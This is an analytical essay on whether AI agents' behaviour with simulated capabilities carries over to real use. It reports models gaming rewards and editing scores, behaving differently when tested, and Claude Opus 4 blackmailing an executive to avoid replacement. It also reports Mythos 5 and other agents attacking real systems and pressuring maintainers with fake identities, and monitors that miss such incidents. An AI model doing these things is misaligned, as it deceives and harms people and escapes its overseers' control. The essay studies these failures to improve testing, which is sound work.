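IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games with built-in loopholes. In one, models received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles, and learned to behave safely when a request was written like a test and unsafely when it was written like an ordinary user's. In another, models graded their own answers, and when audits were rare they learned to claim that every answer was correct. In a third, models could raise a word-overlap score by writing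 worse summaries, and in a fourth, they could edit the field that held their score.

According to an IBM Research article, models that had learned one exploit often applied it to new tasks or found other exploits faster. Fine-tuning a second model on a cheating model's output made the second one cheat more. The article gives no rates, so the size of these effects is unclear. It also presents the problem as one that can arise even with a correct reward, but the self-grading, summary and score-editing games all rewarded the wrong behaviour. The game with different writing styles best matches the conditional policy in the corridor, because the models relied on a surface feature that happened to separate the two kinds of episode.

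### From modest powers to much greater ones

Developers may also hope that the lesson carries over to an agent that becomes far more capable than any simulation made it. One commenter on *Inner Alignment via Superpowers* found the idea promising for gathering information but doubted it as a plan for alignment, because good behaviour at capability level 1 and on a small training set at level 2 might not lead to good behaviour at level 1 million. Another objection was that the powers designers can easily program are a small part of what a very powerful agent could do. The group replied that an agent with a world model could change anything in its game, but accepted that the limit applies to agents without one.

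A preference for simple rules helps less here than in the corridor. Suppose an agent's proxy goal is to make the scoreboard show a collected coin. At level 1 it walks to the coin, and at level 2 it teleports there. At some much higher level it can edit the scoreboard. The agent has followed one simple rule throughout, with no special case for high capability, so a preference for simple rules does not steer training away from it.

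An agent could also go wrong without any change in how it weighs its options. Baum and colleagues argue that a reward can teach a rule only as a penalty to weigh against gains, so an agent will break the rule if it gains enough by doing so. Suppose an agent learns in training to treat deleting a colleague's files as a penalty of 10, and deleting them never gains it more than 5 in simulation. It leaves the files alone in every episode. Once it is capable enough to find a plan in which deleting them gains 100, the same weighing leads it to delete them. This argument assumes that the agent weighs gains against penalties. Baum and colleagues allow that something more like a firm prohibition might form inside a network, but nothing in the reward specifically selects for it.

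The argument for broader training sets is that models then have to extrapolate less. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to teaching a network to recognize forks. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines only has to interpolate to recognize one with four, but it has to extrapolate to recognize one with six, and is quite likely to get that wrong. The post proposes training models on many generated scenarios that involve high-stakes decisions, such as one in which a user argues persuasively that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control. Irrelevant details would vary widely, so the model would have to learn what matters in the decision. The post suggests that a small proportion of such examples might help.

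Work in other areas gives some support to the idea that the lesson holds. In an early experiment on autonomous flight cited in the post, widely varying the walls, lighting and furniture in simulation greatly improved performance in the real world. In the theory of Marty and colleagues, more varied training environments can reduce how much data a learner needs before it gives up a shortcut. Neither result concerns an agent that gains new abilities, and according to the post, little research has directly tested the effect of broader training on alignment.

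It also warns that such training could backfire. If developers train a system to seek power ruthlessly and only at the end train it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant, a strong reasoner might decide it had been mistaken about its goals. Rewarding restraint in a few expanded episodes could fail in the same way if the rest of training rewards the opposite.

These arguments support training at several levels of capability and then testing above the highest one, rather than between two of them. For example, designers could train a coin agent that can rewrite up to three cells, then test it when it can rewrite ten. Success with ten cells would be better evidence of how the agent would behave with greater capability than success with two, though ten is still far from level 1 million.

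### When a test becomes training data

Once developers use a capability to correct an agent, good behaviour with that capability is no longer independent evidence about the agent's goal. The agent may have learned the true goal, or only how to behave in episodes where it has that capability.

In a hypothetical example, developers train 100 agents, 20 of which have a proxy goal, and a test with a held-back capability catches 16 of those 20. If the developers discard the 16, then 4 of the remaining 84 agents, or about 5%, have a proxy goal. Suppose they instead train the 16 on the test episodes until they pass, which corrects the goal in 8 of them and teaches the other 8 only to pass. All 100 agents now pass, but 12% still have a proxy goal, and the test can no longer find them.

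Developers can make a test less reliable without training on it directly. If they keep adjusting the reward or the mix of episodes until an agent passes, they are selecting agents by their test results. Baum and colleagues count an episode as part of the training process even if its result affects only a decision about deployment. They also argue that disguising the test doesn't solve the problem for long. If developers train on disguised episodes, an agent can learn whatever still distinguishes those episodes from real use, and this is easier for models that recognize tests.

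A failure is still informative, because it shows that the agent will misuse a capability in at least one situation. Developers who want to train on that failure need another capability that exposes the same proxy goal, and there may not be one. In the coin grid, for example, only rewriting cells exposed the preference for yellow things.

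## Simulated and real conditions compared

Even a test that developers keep out of training takes place in a simulation, so its result may not carry over to real use. In the example of the office assistant that could cancel colleagues' bookings, the simulated calendar might respond differently from a real one, perhaps by confirming every cancellation immediately. The assistant might also recognise the test and behave better than usual. And if nobody ever gives it a real tool for cancelling bookings, developers can't compare its simulated behaviour with real behaviour. A more realistic simulator makes the calendar respond more like a real one and may make the test harder to recognise, but it can't provide that comparison.

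### Forecasting ordinary use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to forecast how often new ChatGPT models with ordinary capabilities would misbehave. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, they graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the results. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

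Let $r_c(X\to Y)$ be the rate of misbehaviour $c$ when model $X$ continues conversations that people had with model $Y$, and let $r_c(X)$ be the rate once people use $X$ itself. The method uses the simulated rate directly as its forecast:

$$\hat r_c(X)=r_c(X\to Y)$$

Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When an actual rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 since the previous release, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. An older method, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, covers only some of the categories. In those categories, simulation got the direction of these larger changes right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older method.

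The correlation is less impressive than it looks. If some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every release, a forecast can correlate well just by ranking them correctly, and so can a forecast of no change. Williams and colleagues found the no-change forecast hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, where they fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It did well on the rates that changed a lot and badly on the rest, and developers can't know in advance which rates will change.

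The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations, so that any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulated and real environments. These differences explained most of the largest errors. If the simulated environment had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it.

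### Tools that respond unlike real ones

Robotics researchers have long dealt with simulators that differ from the world. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the same analysis to language-model agents. If $\psi_s(\pi)$ is a policy's score in simulation and $\psi_r(\pi)$ is its score on the same measure in reality, the gap is

$$G(\pi)=\psi_s(\pi)-\psi_r(\pi)$$

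Researchers trace the gap between simulated and real conditions to differences in what the agent observes, which actions it can take, what those actions lead to, and how they are rewarded. With a real calendar, a colleague might write in Chinese, two tools might share a name, the server might time out, or a cancellation might cost money. In one experiment they cite, GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones. Models often understood such requests and chose the right tool, but filled in its fields in the user's language when the software expected English.

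*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) added 22 kinds of fault, based on bug reports and earlier studies, to 199 tool-use tasks. Across 21 models, typing errors and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Misleading information about the tools, such as their cost or speed, lowered it by roughly 40%, and errors returned by the tools lowered it by roughly 30%. The team also trained a small model on tasks with altered requests, tool lists and descriptions. This training closed about 27% of the gap for tool errors, even though it included no such errors.

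These faults were simulated, so the figures show how sensitive agents are to problems that a clean simulator leaves out. They do not measure the gap between a simulator and any live tool. The figures concern skill, but errors can also affect what a test reveals about goals. Agents in PropensityBench often turned to the harmful tool after the safe one had failed, and a simulator in which everything works could hide that behaviour.

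Williams and colleagues tried to make simulated tools more realistic, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. One language model wrote the tools' responses. Another acted as a judge, which saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. With all four, the judge chose the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

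### Capabilities with nothing to check against

The aids that made those tools realistic all rely on existing systems and records of their use. Developers who invent a tool for taking over servers have no past responses to copy, so they have to decide what it returns. They also can't test the simulation by asking a judge to pick out the real continuation, because there isn't one.

Forecasts have the same limitation. The logs of an assistant that can't cancel bookings contain few requests that might lead it to cancel one wrongly, so replaying them with a cancellation tool added would miss many of the situations the tool creates. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. Developers could still simulate the new situations and calculate a rate of misuse, but they would have no real rate to compare it with. In the OpenAI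 study, comparison with real rates exposed the 21-fold error.

Simulations can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Episodes with extra simulated capabilities could expose such failures sooner by making them easier to commit, but the failure rate in those episodes would be a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

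Some simulated capabilities later become real. A company can grant a permission it previously simulated and compare the results. A simulated skill is harder to check, because a model that has since acquired the skill has usually changed in other ways. The coin agent will never teleport outside its grid, so nobody can check that forecast.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it partly with a method from a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of traditional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions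 or a request for a file called "solution.py".

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the team also examined GPT-5.2's reasoning during the tasks. The model explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% of samples in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how its work would be overseen more often, in 62% and 76% of samples in the two groups and 0.12% of real conversations. On all these measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

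That realism came from reusing text written by real people. An expanded episode loses some of it when the tool list includes a tool that no real user's assistant has.

A model that recognises a simulation may also behave differently in it. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to replace the model was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said the scenario was a test.

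This is a correlation, because the researchers let the model form its own view in each run. Reading the emails closely in some runs might have led it both to notice how contrived they were and to think of a better option than blackmail. It might also have decided what to do first and then described the scenario to suit that decision. To find out whether the belief affects the model's behavior, researchers have to change only the evidence it sees about whether the scenario is real.

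### When the "simulation" was the internet

In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote during the incident that its surroundings were simulated.

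Anthropic at first reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It later called that claim too strong. Researchers showed the tool results one at a time to other copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

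The researchers then replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, and added signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model said the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Adding an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

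A model's statement about whether a setting is real can change a great deal while its behaviour stays the same. In the two Anthropic studies, Opus 4 behaved better when it called the scenario a test, while Mythos 5 gave the supposed simulation as a reason to carry on. Both responses make sense, since a model that thinks people are judging it has a reason to be careful, and one that thinks nobody can get hurt has less of one. A weakness of the replays is that they began partway through, when the model was already pursuing a questionable plan.

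Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Evidence that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. An internal research model stopped when it realised that the internet was real, but carried on in most replays.

Developers who simulate dangerous powers therefore need a barrier that works whatever the model believes. Instructions are a weak substitute. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when three steps came in between. Monitoring the model's reasoning can fail too. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning and treated the environment as simulated.

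Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real conditions. The newer models may be safer, or they may be better at recognising when their actions have no victims.

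### A live test and a simulated one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published results from both kinds of setting. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which seven models were to attack a simulated network and were deliberately given access to the live internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press an open-source project to accept malicious code, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

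According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could and couldn't use the internet.

In September, AISI reported that in a test run entirely in simulation, OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

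Comparing the two sets of results cannot isolate the effect of the live internet, because too much else differed. Most of the live actions came from an Anthropic model, while the published summary of the simulated test concerns OpenAI models. AISI designed the simulated test to look for this behaviour, but came across the live cases during a routine measurement of skill. In some live runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. The live runs also affected one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Any of these differences could raise or lower the rate of unsanctioned actions.

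OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Agents that cannot tell the difference

If a misaligned agent always recognises a test, it can behave well until deployment, and the test is useless. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models an agent that can't tell the difference. Developers run $N$ tests that look the same as the real task, erase the agent's memory after each one, and then decide whether to deploy it.

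An aligned agent always takes the good action. Once deployed, a misaligned agent gains $R$ from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. It gets 0 if the developers never deploy it, and what it does in tests has no direct value to it. Because it can't distinguish the episodes, it has to choose the good action with the same probability $\gamma$ in all of them. Suppose the developers deploy only agents that pass every test. The misaligned agent's expected payoff is then

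$$\gamma^{N}\big[(1-\gamma)R-\gamma\big]$$

which is highest at

$$\gamma^{*}=\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}$$

With $R=1$ and one test, the agent takes the good action 25% of the time, so it has a 25% chance of deployment. With ten tests, it takes the good action about 45% of the time and has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of passing them all. More tests therefore catch more misaligned agents, and any that pass behave better once deployed. Chen and colleagues prove that with enough tests, developers can catch nearly all misaligned agents, even if the agent gets imperfect information about whether an episode is real.

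An agent that knows it will never be able to teleport in deployment can conclude that any episode with teleporting is a test. Developers can therefore keep the agent uncertain only by adding capabilities that it could plausibly have in real use, such as a new permission. This uncertainty is useful only if the agent plans around deployment, because an agent that has simply learned to move right isn't hiding anything.

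### A matched experiment

None of these studies gave the same model both a simulated and a real version of the same added capability. The tool for cancelling bookings would suit such an experiment because its misuse does little harm and is easy to undo. A group of employees could agree to let an assistant use their real calendars for a month, with someone ready to restore any booking it wrongly cancels.

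Every run would use the same model, the same rule against cancelling without consent, and a request for a room when none is free. The researchers would randomly assign each run a simulated or a real tool. They would also randomly assign it either ordinary office wording or wording that suggests a test. If $m$ is the share of runs in which the assistant breaks the rule, the experiment produces four rates:

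| | Simulated tool | Real tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | $m_{S,O}$ | $m_{R,O}$ |
| Test-like wording | $m_{S,T}$ | $m_{R,T}$ |

A typical safety test measures $m_{S,T}$, while developers want to know $m_{R,O}$. The difference between them has two parts:

$$m_{S,T}-m_{R,O}=(m_{S,T}-m_{R,T})+(m_{R,T}-m_{R,O})$$

The first bracket is the effect of simulating the tool, and the second is the effect of making the situation look like a test. To distinguish a 5% rate from a 10% rate by the usual statistical standards, the researchers would need about 430 runs in each of the four groups.

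The assistant's first choice provides a check on the design, because the assistant cannot know whether the calendar is real until the calendar first responds. With the same wording, the first choice should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. If it isn't, something has revealed the simulation. Any later difference comes from how the tools respond.

Before using the real tool, the researchers should publish their forecast for it. They should also compare that forecast with a simple alternative, such as how often the assistant breaks rules with the calendar tools it already has.

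To test the 2022 proposal, researchers would first train two versions of the model for the same number of steps, one with the simulated tool and a correct reward, the other without the tool. Both versions would then use the real tool. If the first version behaves better only with the simulated tool, it has learned a rule that depends on the simulation. Some runs should include a colleague who has agreed to give up a room, because a version that still refuses to cancel the booking has only learned to avoid the tool. Both versions should also do ordinary tasks without the tool, where finishing would mean breaking a different rule, to see whether the training improves behavior there too.

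Access to a calendar is very different from access to a server, so accurate forecasts of a system's behaviour with one would not justify trusting forecasts for the other. The researchers could repeat the experiment with gradually riskier permissions, such as sending messages and then spending small sums, as long as they can still reverse the results. If the gap between simulated and real behaviour grew with the risk, developers would have a reason to distrust simulations of powers too dangerous to test for real.
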